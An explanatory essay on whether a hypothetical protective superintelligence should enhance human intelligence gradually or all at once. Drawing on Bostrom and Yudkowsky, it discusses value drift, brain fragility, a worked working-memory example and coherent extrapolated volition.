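# Gradual or rapid enhancement: keeping values continuous when minds change themselves

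## What a limit on the speed of enhancement would mean

Human enhancement is the use of technology to give people abilities that nature did not. For decades, philosophers have mostly debated whether it should happen at all, usually with drugs, implants or gene editing in mind. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, also ask how fast it should happen. A protective AI would be a superintelligence aligned with human interests, whose task is to keep humanity safe. No such system exists, but if one did, it could probably work out how to make people much more intelligent than anyone has ever been. It would then have to decide whether to give the whole change at once to anyone who asked, spread it over years, or refuse.

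The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) to answer the "bioconservatives", whom he describes as often favouring broad bans on enhancement because they fear a slide towards a debased state that is no longer human. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays supply much of the discussion of pace, are both transhumanists, who think humanity can and should improve on its own nature. Neither doubts that becoming much smarter could be good. How fast it should happen is a separate question, and a reader who rejects enhancement altogether will not share their starting point.

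The worry behind a speed limit is that a person who wakes up vastly more intelligent may no longer care about what mattered to them the night before, and may not see why they should. Growing up also changes people enormously, but it takes about twenty years, and they experience the change as it happens.

### The terms

Here, an enhancement is a change to a brain or mind that raises its abilities beyond the present human range. Coffee does not count, because a person on coffee is still well within that range. Nor does a capable AI assistant on a phone, however much its owner gets done with it. *AI as IA* (2025), an overview of ways to use AI to raise human intellect, distinguishes altering someone's own cognitive functioning from using AI as a tool. It raises the concern that tools can lead to mental atrophy, while its concerns about alterations are that they may need invasive procedures and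 that they raise questions about a person's liberty over their own mind.

Self-modification is a deliberate change to a mind's workings that the mind makes or requests itself. A smoker who takes a drug to dull the craving is doing a mild version, since he has chosen to get rid of one of his own wants. Stronger versions change the faculties the mind uses to make such decisions. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) describes AI systems whose self-modification extends to their evaluators and even to the tests by which anyone would recognise them as the same systems. A person whose enhancement alters their judgement has the same difficulty, because they would have to use the altered judgement to check the result.

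Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not endorse even if someone explained the change. For example, a doctor might train to treat the poor, take a job at an expensive clinic for a year to clear her debts, and twenty years later find poor patients tiresome. Her younger self could understand how this happened and still be dismayed. Value continuity is a chain of changes in what a person cares about, each of which the person can understand and endorse at the time. For example, a boy who likes marching bands might take up the trumpet, hear jazz from his teacher, and at fifty love music that would have sounded like noise to him at ten.

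Continuity and drift are not exact opposites, as the doctor's case shows. She may well have endorsed each small compromise when she made it. Her values were continuous from one step to the next, but they still drifted from where they began. Any rule that checks only one step at a time will miss cases like hers.

Two of Yudkowsky's ideas come up throughout the debate. One is fun theory, his inquiry into what would make very long and enhanced lives worth living. He began it in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) and reworked it in a series of blog posts several years later. Its rule about pace, as summarized in *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009), is that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot integrate the new intelligence.

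Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a person's extrapolated volition as what they would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown closer to who they wish to be. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's extrapolated volition is for box B.

### Four meanings of "gradual"

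Someone who asks for gradual enhancement could want small steps, so that little of the mind changes at once. They could want the change to be slow in calendar time, or slow relative to the mind's own thinking time, so that it can think enough between changes. Or they could want pauses at which somebody checks how the enhancement is going and can reverse it if it is going badly.

Change can be slow, come in small steps or be reversible without being all three. A mind could go through a thousand tiny changes in a morning. It could also change slowly, making one enormous leap every century, and become a very different mind each time. Ageing is slow and comes in small steps, but nobody knows how to reverse it.

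People all think at roughly the same speed today, so a calendar year gives everyone about the same amount of time to think. Enhancement could change that. A mind that ran 8,766 times faster than a human one would get through a year's worth of human thought every hour. A person who spent the year between two changes in a dreamless sleep would have had no time to get used to the first change, even though a year had passed.

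Yudkowsky's advice mixes several of these. His rule about pace seems to concern thinking time, since integrating new intelligence takes thought. Another item in *31 Laws of Fun* is about step size. He recommends changing people's surroundings before their minds, and then preferring small cognitive changes to big ones. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he suggests changing people slowly, at "some eudaimonic rate of personal improvement", where "eudaimonic" means roughly "suited to a flourishing life". He does not say which clock would measure the rate.

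### A tenfold gain in working memory

Working memory is a convenient example because psychologists can measure it. It holds the small amount of information a person is thinking about at the moment. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025) says the contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. Psychologists measure capacity in chunks, which are familiar items such as a word or a well-known date. George Miller's early estimate was about seven chunks, and Nelson Cowan later revised it to about four.

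Researchers still disagree about whether working memory holds four chunks or seven, but four is adequate as a starting point. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments on tasks used to support each figure. They concluded that a task associated with seven and a briefly shown version of one associated with four measure the same capacity, but that the mental operation itself takes up one unit in the second task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes work in which people recalled only about three chunks when the experimenters blocked silent rehearsal.

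A working memory capacity of forty items would be far above any known. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (Balakhonov and Rose, 2017) tested two carrion crows and estimated their capacity at about four items, very close to that of rhesus monkeys. It also notes that capacity correlates with intelligence in people, so a jump to forty would probably affect more than a person's memory for things like phone numbers.

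Suppose a woman named Ruth, aged forty, wants it.

If Ruth had the enhancement overnight, she would go to bed able to hold four things in mind and wake able to hold forty. She might then be able to keep a whole argument in view, along with the objections and the replies to them, and she would presumably give up some of her old opinions that morning. But there would have been no intermediate stage at which she could see both the old reasons and the new ones and judge whether the exchange was fair.

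She could have it in a day, in 24 hourly steps of 10% each. Because the steps compound, they multiply her capacity by about 9.85, from four items to a little over 39. The first step adds 0.4 of an item, so on average she manages a fifth item on two tries out of five, and she might not notice. The last step adds about 3.6 items, nearly as much as she had to begin with. After twelve steps she has gained only about a quarter of the total increase. A limit of 10% per step therefore permits larger and larger changes as her capacity grows.

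Whether this is better than the overnight version depends on what the limit is for. Small steps may help if the danger is that a big jump would damage the brain, provided an hour is long enough for the brain to settle. If the danger is that she has no time to digest what is happening to her, an hour per step hardly helps. If her thinking also ran 8,766 times faster, she would have a year of thought after each step, but her husband would still have had only one day.

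Ruth could take one step a year and finish at sixty-four. Her pace can be compared loosely with a child's, though the units in the developmental theory that Morra and colleagues describe are not quite the same as Cowan's chunks. In that theory, capacity starts at one unit at about age three and grows by about half a unit a year, up to perhaps seven units in adolescence. Ruth's first annual step would be close to a child's pace, and her last would be about seven times as fast. At a child's pace throughout, the gain would take 72 years.

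Or she could take one step a year, try each change for a month, and then keep it or undo it, which gives her 24 occasions to stop. This should catch any effect she can notice and dislike, such as headaches or losing patience with her children. It is much weaker against a change she has come to like, because she would be deciding with the new mind. It would help to write down beforehand what would count as a bad result, or to give a say to people who knew her before. But each trial would still compare her only with the Ruth of a year earlier, and the doctor got where she did through comparisons like that.

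The size of a reversal matters as well. Undoing one year's step is a small change. After twenty years, though, Ruth would have a capacity of about 27, and returning to four would mean losing 85% of it. That would also be a drastic overnight change, and the person who would have to agree to it would have spent years on projects and friendships that need the larger mind.

### What could go missing

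A limit on the speed of enhancement might be meant to protect at least three things: the person, the person's values, and their ties to other people. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) similarly considers objections about personal identity, commitments and ways of life separately. He uses "posthuman" to mean having at least one general capacity, in health, cognition or emotion, far above what any present human could reach without new technology.

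If a change destroys the person, nobody is left to benefit from it. Bostrom imagines turning an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have the better life, but if Bloggs loses all his memories, goals and skills in the process, it is hard to see how Bloggs benefits. Bostrom doubts that Bloggs would survive even a gradual transformation, so slowness alone does not guarantee survival. He thinks enhancement differs because someone could keep their memories and goals while gaining new abilities. Some writers use "identity" more loosely. The philosopher Brey (2008) defines it as the collection of attributes that make someone a unique person, especially in their own eyes. Almost any serious enhancement will change identity in that sense, as will a divorce.

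A person can lose her values and still be the same person. A doctor who trained to treat the poor may stop caring about that, but she is still the same woman and still owes the bank the same debts.

A person can lose ties while keeping both of the others. In Bostrom's cheerful sketch of someone becoming posthuman, new friends with more serious conversation replace the old ones from the pub at an early stage, when every ability is still within the natural human range. He also considers a Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman could be bad for him, all things considered. Bostrom regards this as a special case, and losing friends as in the first example seems to me more common.

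Slowness in calendar time protects a person's relationships, because her friends and spouse live by the calendar. Her values depend more on thinking time and on honest checks. Bostrom lists seven conditions that would make the case for continued identity strongest, and only one is that the change be gradual and extended over time. Others are that the subject freely and competently chooses each step, keeps her memories and many of her basic desires, keeps many of her relationships, and can still exercise her old capacities from time to time. He does not require all seven, and he objects to holding technology to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion.

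A protective AI could limit the pace of changes to thought and feeling and still cure people as quickly as it was able to. Bostrom writes that if a scientist switched off the ageing process in his cells overnight, he might worry about whether he would wake up if the procedure failed, but not if it succeeded.

### The cost of going slowly

A limit can also do harm. Bostrom argues that if people ordinarily matured into posthumans, everyone would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune, just as they now do when a child does not develop normal adult abilities. On the yearly plan, Ruth spends 24 years less enhanced than she could have been on the first morning. That is 2.4% of a thousand-year life, but it may be all the time a seventy-year-old with an ordinary lifespan has left, which is a good reason to deal with ageing first.

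People also have values they would be better off without, sometimes by their own standards. In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self. A rule that made Fred wait years for that change would preserve a motive he rejects, and it would leave Steve in danger for longer. *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, gives bloodlust as an example of a value that people might choose to drop as they enhance themselves, while keeping others such as curiosity.

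It is not always easy to tell correction from drift. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in the present and being horrified by parts of it, and explains that the world has improved since Franklin's time. A reader asked in a comment how anyone knows that. Perhaps Franklin would be horrified because some of what he saw was horrifying. The definition of value drift suggests testing this by explaining the change to the earlier self and seeing whether he comes to agree. That might take a few months of conversation with Franklin, but it may be impossible if the earlier mind can hold only four things at a time and the explanation needs forty.

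## Why large changes may break a brain, and how much growth a life needs

In *Growing Up is Hard* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the parts of a human brain fit each other as they are now, and that improving one is likely to upset others. If so, the example of Ruth may have been wrong to assume that her working memory could grow tenfold and leave the rest of her mind in order. Yudkowsky thinks becoming much smarter is harder than designing a new intelligent species, because a designer could start afresh instead of modifying an existing brain.

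### Parts that fit each other

Every part of the brain evolved alongside all the others, and natural selection kept the versions that worked together. Selection did not favor a version for how well it would have worked in a larger or differently balanced brain, so there was never any pressure to make brains easy to upgrade.

Yudkowsky argues that many generations of selection have made brains able to withstand only the kinds of changes their ancestors faced. Brains cope well with losing a neuron, because neurons have always died, but nobody's ancestors had a frontal cortex twice the usual size. A solution that evolved for one problem sometimes works for a new one, but often it doesn't.

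He cites psychosis as evidence that the tolerable range is narrow, and attributes it to a slight imbalance in the brain's chemical messengers. This explanation is too simple for schizophrenia, which involves many genes and probably begins with brain development. But a fairly simple chemical change can be enough to cause psychotic symptoms, since amphetamines or ketamine can produce them in someone who was well an hour earlier.

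The danger grows as changes pile up. If the first one works, the second acts on a brain already somewhat outside the range its parts evolved for, and by the fifth or sixth, the brain may have no tolerance left. Yudkowsky also worries about changes that nobody notices. Some kinds of madness might take a while to show, and a person's goals might shift gradually as her emotional balance changed. In a mild case, one reader of the essay said that an antidepressant had improved his energy and mood but also made him prone to pointless arguments, which he doubted a less introspective person would have noticed.

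Yudkowsky thinks enhancement may still be possible, but that people who experiment on themselves without understanding the results would be in a race against madness, even if they kept backups. A superintelligence might find a gradual path to greater intelligence by working out what each part of a particular brain does and, whenever it changed one thing, adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. Someone who asks to be a hundred times as smart in one go is asking for a different cognitive architecture, and he thinks that would amount to erasing the person and putting somebody else in her place.

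The need for a brain's parts to fit together does not show that enhancement must be gradual. If an AI could adjust every dependent part, the engineering would allow it to adjust them all in one night. That might even be safer than changing them one by one, since the AI would never have to keep a half-converted brain running. The case for gradual change must rest on other grounds, such as the AI's imperfect knowledge or the person's wish to still be there at the end.

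### What Williams syndrome shows

Yudkowsky's main example of altered balance is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with it are often extraordinarily friendly, and many show little fear of strangers as children. They usually find it very hard to copy a drawing or put shapes together.

He takes his explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. In Williams syndrome, the back part of the cortex is unusually small, while the frontal lobes are close to normal. Deacon suggests that frontal signals, including some social emotions, therefore dominate more than they should. Yudkowsky adds that someone constantly drawn to words would get a lot of verbal practice, which might explain why people with the syndrome talk so well. If so, enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex might have a similar effect.

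Brain scans support the account of the anatomy fairly well. They show that people with Williams syndrome have smaller brains, with some of the clearest losses in parietal areas that handle space and shape. But the evidence doesn't support the account of language. Children with the syndrome usually start talking late, and although their vocabulary is good compared with their spatial skills, it is typically no better than average for their age and often worse.

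Neuroscientists now also have explanations for the friendliness that don't require a frontal cortex that is relatively too big. In people with the syndrome, the amygdala, which helps to detect threats, reacts less than usual to angry faces, and its links with the frontal cortex work differently. Mice that lack just one of the affected genes in certain forebrain neurons become unusually sociable and have less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. A drug that promotes myelin brought their behaviour back towards normal.

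People with an extra copy of the same stretch of chromosome provide better support for Yudkowsky's general point. They often have severe social anxiety and are afraid to speak to strangers, while people missing a copy tend to be too friendly. This suggests a narrow working range. But both conditions shape the brain from conception, so we can learn little from them about how an adult brain would respond to a change spread over years.

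### A test for proposed improvements

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned a similar suspicion into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They ask of any proposed enhancement why, if it is such an improvement, people have not already evolved it. Some drugs, for example, aim to improve memory by raising levels of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain. If higher levels had no drawbacks, a small mutation could have produced them long ago. Perhaps the drug fills limited memory with trivia, or makes people forget something else.

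There are three good kinds of explanation for why evolution has not already made a proposed enhancement. Conditions may have changed, so that something with serious drawbacks for our ancestors now has only minor ones. People may want something that selection does not favour, such as contraception. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. If none of these explanations applies, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback.

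Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to make people much more intelligent, uses a version called "Algernon's law", after Daniel Keyes's story about a man whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) lists six ways around it. For instance, engineers can use metal wires and radio, which were not available to evolution. People can also accept a brain that burns more energy, because they have plenty of food.

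Ruth's proposal is hard to judge by this test, because nobody is sure why working memory holds only about four items. If a larger one uses too much energy, she can eat more. But if a narrow focus helps people ignore distractions and pick out patterns, expanding to forty items may be a mistake even with enough energy. The test also doesn't show how fast she should make the change. It can give her reason to think there is probably a drawback, and small steps might help her find it before she has gone very far.

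### Changing what someone feels

Memory is fairly safe to alter compared with emotion. *Changing Emotions* (Yudkowsky, 2009) uses the example of a man who wants to become a woman in brain as well as body. The example is a thought experiment about rewriting a brain and has little to do with how transgender people transition.

Even a new body would require new maps of touch and movement in the brain. A judo expert would have to relearn judo, unless an AI adjusted his skills for him. Changing the rest of the brain overnight would mean rearranging trillions of connections, and Yudkowsky says he would not call the woman who woke up "me". A gradual change is also difficult because, in his account, evolution selected for working male brains and working female brains, but not for working stages in between. The designer might have to rebuild other parts of the brain to keep it working during the conversion.

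The woman may also be unable to understand the man she remembers being if the circuits that formed his memories no longer exist. Yudkowsky's solution is to keep both sets of circuits, so that she can recall his experiences with the ones that recorded them. No brain of that kind has ever existed. Preserving the person could require a more complicated brain than merely producing a woman would.

Some of this depends on an exaggerated picture of the sexes. A reader who had transitioned objected that the essay treats gendered behaviour as built in, and compared gender identity to a religion, since both are ways of seeing oneself. Most measured differences between male and female brains are differences in averages, with much overlap. Another reader suggested giving the man the body and the hormones and letting his brain adapt, which fits Yudkowsky's own advice to change people's surroundings before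 their minds. The worry about intermediate stages remains despite these objections, because it applies to any conversion between two designs that each work as a whole.

So does his warning about reversal: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." This is the weak point of Ruth's month-long trials, especially for changes of feeling, because a change that made her indifferent to her children could also remove her reason for undoing it. In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky worries about people accepting powers they are not wise enough to handle, and a control panel for one's own feelings would be a good example.

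### Objections

Several readers thought *Growing Up is Hard* made the brain sound too delicate. One cited the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who describes robustness as a basic property of living things. Others pointed out that people often recover abilities after serious brain damage, as undamaged regions take over. If the brain can do that, it could presumably adapt to a small enlargement of the frontal cortex, and then to another a few years later.

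This is a good reason to expect small changes to go better than Yudkowsky suggests, provided the brain has time to adapt, but it is less reassuring about large ones. Kitano holds that systems that evolve to withstand common disturbances tend to be fragile against unusual ones. The reader who cited him also conceded that a brain that resists harm will resist deliberate improvement in the same way. Recovery after an injury is also usually partial. A stroke patient who learns to speak again may still tire quickly or lose words.

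The economist Robin Hanson suggested avoiding the problem of balance by speeding up every part of the brain, or adding neurons to every part, in the same proportion. This is a clever answer because the relative strength of the signals would stay the same. Limits on the speed and number of neurons kept such brains from evolving, so their absence is not evidence that the approach would fail.

Speeding up works best for a brain running on a computer. A biological brain has no single clock to speed up, and it learns partly by linking events that happen within a certain interval of each other. If Ruth's neurons ran a hundred times faster and the world did not, the end of a sentence would seem to her to come long after its beginning. She would also think the same kinds of thoughts as before, only faster. That may be enough to solve a hard problem, but it would not let her hold forty things in mind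 at once.

Other objectors argued that the limits on our ancestors no longer apply. A baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis, which had to stay narrow enough for walking. Now surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, and food is plentiful. This answers the evolutionary test in the way Bostrom and Sandberg intended, but only for traits that those limits were holding back. It also does not show that a bigger brain works, because if narrow birth canals kept every human head below a certain size, no human brain has ever had to function above that size.

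The objection most relevant to values is that people's goals shift all the time without any technology, and people are generally glad afterwards because they have improved by their new standards. Why should a shift caused by an enhancement be worse?

One reader replied that few people become psychotic sadists in ordinary life, and even fewer of them have godlike powers. Another pointed out that being glad of a change afterwards proves very little. Someone who deleted his own intelligence would not regret it either, and the doctor who lost interest in poor patients may be content. But ordinary change has some safeguards. It usually comes through experiences and arguments that a person can remember and think over, and it happens among people who knew her before. An enhancement could keep or remove these safeguards, and it would probably keep more of them if it left time between changes.

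### When splitting a change helps

Ruth's choice between one jump and 24 steps is a good test of the idea that small changes are safer. Suppose that making the whole change at once carries 0.2 expected failures, so a hundred people who made the jump would suffer about twenty breakdowns in total. The figure is invented because nobody has data.

Suppose also that the risk of a step is proportional to its size raised to the power *k*. The expected number of failures is then 0.2 × (1/24)^*k* for a step of size 1/24, and 0.2 × 24^(1−*k*) for 24 such steps.

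| *k* | Effect of halving a step | Expected failures over 24 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Its risk falls to a quarter | about 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 1 | Its risk falls by half | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | Its risk falls by only 29% | about 0.98 | 62% |

The last column assumes that failures are independent. For the single jump the chance would be 18%.

A *k* of 2 is plausible if brains absorb small disturbances but break under large ones, as a person can walk down a flight of stairs but not safely jump from the top. A *k* of 1 fits if the danger depends only on the total amount of change. If each added neuron had the same tiny chance of turning cancerous, for example, it would not matter how many were added at a time. A *k* below 1 fits if the intervention itself is risky, however little it changes the brain, as opening the skull is. If every operation had the full 0.2 risk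 whatever its size, we would expect 4.8 failures from 24 operations.

A protective AI might remove most of the surgical risk, but a half-converted brain could still be unstable. If it is, making the change in stages adds dangers that making it all at once avoids.

Even the good case gets much worse if fragility accumulates. The calculation assumes that Ruth's last step is as safe as her first, but Yudkowsky argues that it will not be. If *k* is 2 and each step makes her brain 20% more vulnerable to the next, the total risk over 24 steps rises from 0.008 to about 0.14, which removes most of the advantage over the jump. If the increase is 25% per step, the total risk is about 0.29 and she would have done better to jump.

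If her brain recovers between steps, the original 0.008 may be about right. That is a reason to consider the time between changes as well as their size. The right interval depends on how fast brains adapt to enhancement, which nobody knows.

The number of failures does not measure how bad they are. A failure after a small step will often be milder and easier to undo than one after a complete transformation, so Ruth might sensibly prefer 24 steps even when *k* is 1. This advantage shrinks if problems are slow to appear. If a problem takes three years to appear, she will have taken three more steps by then and may not know which one to undo.

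### Value drift in recent proposals

In 2009 Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who asked why anyone should build AI instead of just augmenting humans. He has since become much keener on augmentation. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls augmentation one of the most hopeful strategies for aligning AI. It describes humans as "pre-aligned" because they already share basic motivations and values.

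The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The page expresses hope for people one or two steps beyond Einstein, while the essay warned against becoming a hundred times as smart. A brain slightly beyond Einstein's would still be close to the range in which human brains are known to work.

Benson-Tilsen's target is intelligence about seven standard deviations above average, which roughly one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He would go no further, because of the added risk. He considers value drift most likely with brain emulation, in which a scanned brain is copied into a computer and then improved. The structures below the cortex have a lot to do with what people care about, and they are harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied. Engineers would fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work, whereas a child's mind takes shape among people.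 The other methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* start from a living human brain or the normal process that grows one. Benson-Tilsen is still sceptical of emulation, mainly because of the danger, in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), which he wrote under his online name, TsviBT.

He prefers to let parents choose among the genes their children might inherit. This could be a modest change, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 10,000 genetic variants each raised intelligence slightly, and people had an even chance of carrying each one, the average person would have 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A child seven standard deviations above average would have 5,350, compared with 5,250 for a natural genius at five, and all of those variants would already be working in other people's brains.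 *How to Make Superbabies* (2025) argues for editing the genes of embryos, but urges caution beyond the range of natural genomes because there is so little data on side effects there.

Such a child also grows up at a child's pace and has no earlier, less intelligent self whose values could drift, although the parents might find the child's values strange. This doesn't help Ruth, who is forty. Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing genes in adult brains might add two or three standard deviations at best. He is also sceptical of reprogramming adult brain cells on a large scale, because he sees huge risks of damaging existing mental structures and causing mental illness.

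*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons why human intelligence amplification might do harm, including several that its author does not fully believe. One of these is that it could make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult, which would be a disaster unless she also gained an adult's self-control. Another is that society would be worse at passing on its values to people so far outside the usual range, and at noticing when those people were mistaken. Fast changes could also leave behind existing institutions, which have adapted to present conditions.

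He also suggests that a change of values may depend more on time than on clever ideas, because people need a while to work through conflicts between what they say they value and how they behave. He is thinking of society's response to AI, but if the same is true of a single enhanced person, she could gain new abilities overnight and need years to develop the judgement to use them. This delay seems a better argument for a slow pace than the fragility of neurons, because better surgery would not remove it.

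Against this, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that wisdom and good values depend on understanding, which more intelligence would improve. It also uses Bostrom's "reversal test", arguing that making people less intelligent would not make the world safer and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. Even if this is right, it leaves open how quickly people should become more intelligent.

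These posts contain no measurements of value drift. The nearest evidence is that intelligence correlates only weakly with known personality traits, usually below 0.3. If a trait's correlation with intelligence is 0.25, someone seven standard deviations above average in intelligence would be expected to be 1.75 standard deviations from average on that trait. Friends would notice, but many people are already at least that unusual. However, these correlations come from people within the ordinary range of intelligence and may not hold beyond it.

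### How fast a life has to improve

Too little growth could also be bad for someone who lives a very long time. In *Continuous Improvement*, another of his essays on fun theory, Yudkowsky asks how quickly a life must get better to remain worth living, and whether the universe has room for that much improvement.

He starts from the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to get used to good fortune. In an early study, lottery winners were not significantly happier than other people, and people paralysed in accidents were less unhappy than they had expected to be. The evidence is now weaker, since a much larger study of Swedish lottery players found that big winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But if people do adapt, they may need regular improvements to feel that life is going well. These improvements may also need to grow in proportion to what people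 already have, because people tend to notice a difference only when it is at least a certain fraction of that.

Suppose someone wants her life to get 2% better every year, and the value of a life grows as the cube of brain size. Her brain then has to grow by about 0.66% a year, which means it needs ten times the resources every 350 years. At that rate, she would use up the observable universe's roughly 10^80 atoms in about 28,000 years.

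This limit is generous because it assumes a brain that starts as one atom. A human brain already has about 10^26 atoms, so it can grow by only 54 more factors of ten, which lowers the limit to roughly 19,000 years. She would run out of matter even sooner, because nothing could bring her any from more than 19,000 light years away in that time. If Ruth kept up her 10% a year and her brain had to grow in proportion, she would reach 10^80 atoms in about 1,300 years.

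Growth by a fixed percentage each year can't last forever, though halving the percentage roughly doubles how long it can last. Yudkowsky suggests growing by a fixed amount each year instead, which could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology. How fast people need to grow to enjoy their lives would therefore affect how long they could live.

The arithmetic hardly restricts anyone's growth for the first few centuries. A single tenfold increase in brain size uses up one of the 54 factors of ten, whether it takes a night or 350 years. But a sudden jump may waste the enjoyment of getting there. If people value improvement itself, someone who makes the jump overnight goes through 350 years' worth of improvement at once, and may be used to the result within a year.

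That argument depends on the treadmill, and an AI might be able to remove it. Yudkowsky is usually wary of changing minds, but if genes hold each person near a fixed level of happiness, he would delete that fixed level "without a qualm". He is more hesitant about removing the tendency to get used to good things, which he thinks may be close to boredom, and boredom helps keep people looking for something new. One reader objected even to deleting the fixed level, because their own low level drove them to create things.

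A fixed yearly gain has a different drawback, which is that it shrinks relative to what a person already has. If Ruth added 0.4 of an item to her working memory every year, she would have 404 items after a thousand years, and the next year's gain would be only 0.1%. She will have been bored for centuries if she needs to feel herself improving, but 404 items may keep her busy for a long time if she only needs something new to think about.

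## Working out what people would want if they had grown up further

Ruth could learn what a much larger mind would want by becoming one. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes another way, in which an AI would model her mind, work out how her wishes would develop if she grew, and act on the answer while she stayed as she was. If that is possible, it is not obvious why anyone should have to grow slowly, or at all.

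Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to say what a superintelligence should do for humanity. He did not trust any list of moral rules, even his own, so he wanted the AI to work out what humankind would want and to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. This procedure would be only a starting point and could replace itself with something better. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement, he warns that the proposal is much too difficult for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI. A protective AI is aligned by definition, so the question here is what it should do with its predictions of what people would want.

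### How Fred would change

The extrapolation has four parts. Fred, an imaginary hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of AI, illustrates most of them.

"Knew more" can mean knowing a simple fact, such as which box holds the diamond, or having a whole education. Fred would need years of study before he could say what an AI's code should look like, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise the man he would become. Even so, today's Fred would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, although he has never seen one.

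"Thought faster" applies to someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but, with another week's thought, would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to thinking better, including with more neurons, so it would also apply to Ruth's forty items. The AI would work out what she would want if she had a larger working memory, without giving her one.

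The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" applies to Fred's plan to kill Steve. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but the AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will outlast his belief in them and grow stronger. It therefore gives the plan less weight, based on Fred's own standard.

"Had grown up farther together" means that the prediction has to include how people affect each other's values, often for the better. It can't extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. This condition also has the most obvious bearing on the pace of enhancement, since people can hardly grow up together if one of them changes as much in a night as the rest do in thirty years.

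When a reader asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said the AI would try to approximate an ideal, like adding knowledge to someone's mind and having them think for a year, or seeing what they believed after growing up for fifty years. The AI might finish the calculation in an afternoon, but it would be calculating the result of fifty years of growth. If it modelled an overnight jump instead, it might get a different answer.

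### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names several ways such predictions can go wrong. One is spread, which means unpredictability. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, there is some spread in whether they will want one. More seriously, a person who has not decided what kind of person to become may be unpredictable in hundreds of later choices. But wanting to be better can reduce spread. For example, a man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

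Muddle is self-contradiction in what a person would want. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. A more accurate prediction would not help her, because she already predicts both preferences correctly.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and it also depends on how firm the steps towards that wish were. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. His wish to spare Steve is at a medium distance, because it would seem obvious to him only after a lot of education and argument. Yudkowsky suspects that people would call this a short distance if they routinely modified themselves. A wish is at a long distance if the present person finds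 it incomprehensible, not just shocking. Ruth's future wish might be at a long distance if it depended on an argument with forty parts.

Nobody can yet explain such a wish to Ruth, so nobody can tell whether it is value drift. Growing gradually would replace one large change with many small ones. After 23 annual steps, Ruth could hold about 36 items in mind and would almost be able to follow the argument.

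But short distances add up, as they did for the doctor who lost interest in poor patients. Yudkowsky would have the AI ask what Ruth would count as wisdom if she knew more, then ask the wiser Ruth the same question, and so on, while tracking the total distance from where she began. This gives the prediction an advantage over Ruth's yearly trials, though a protective AI could keep the same record even if she did the growing herself.

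### Warnings and commands

Yudkowsky initially wanted humanity's distant future selves to have much more power to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

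The rule makes sense if a warning excludes fewer futures than a command does. Suppose Ruth has a thousand possible futures and gets a prediction about one of them that she cannot understand. If she follows a warning to avoid that future, she still has 999 left, but if she follows a command to choose it, she loses the other 999. A mistaken command would therefore usually harm her far more than a mistaken warning.

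The wording can be misleading, though. "Do not become more intelligent" would exclude most of the thousand, even though it sounds like a warning. A ban on the overnight jump leaves Ruth many other schedules, while an instruction to take exactly one step a year for 24 years leaves her only one. The rule therefore favors an AI that blocks a few disastrous speeds over one that chooses the best speed for everybody.

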